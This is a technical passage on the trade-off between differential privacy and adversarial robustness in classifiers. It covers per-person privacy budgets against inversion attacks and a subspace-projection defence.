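None of the 52 networks was trained with noisy gradient descent, so the 2026 studies do not test whether privacy noise shortens the distance an input must move to flip its predicted label. Their results still agree in direction with the explanation that adding more noise to a linear classifier's weights hides the training data better but also makes the classifier easier to fool.

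However, a link between leakage and robustness that comes from the choice of features is not evidence for a link that comes from noise, because the proposed mechanisms differ. A network learns non-robust features from its data, and these features help it classify new examples. The noise in the weights is independent of the data and carries no information about the class. A deep network can also replace one set of features with another, whereas a linear classifier can only reweight its inputs.

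Inversion attacks reconstruct a person from all of that person's photographs, about 30 each in the larger face dataset, while differential privacy normally covers one training example. Thirty photographs can move the gradient sum 30 times as far as one, which multiplies ρ by 900. A strict budget of ρ = 0.02 per photograph becomes ρ = 18 per person, or an ε of about 47 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Protecting the person would require limiting the combined contribution of all their photographs.

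Smith and colleagues ask whether any practical defence can reduce reconstruction of training data without reducing robustness. For linear classifiers whose data lie in a known subspace, projecting the weights onto that subspace can at least improve robustness without weakening privacy. The projection removes only noise outside the subspace, which did not hide anything about the data, so removing it does not help any attack on the training data.
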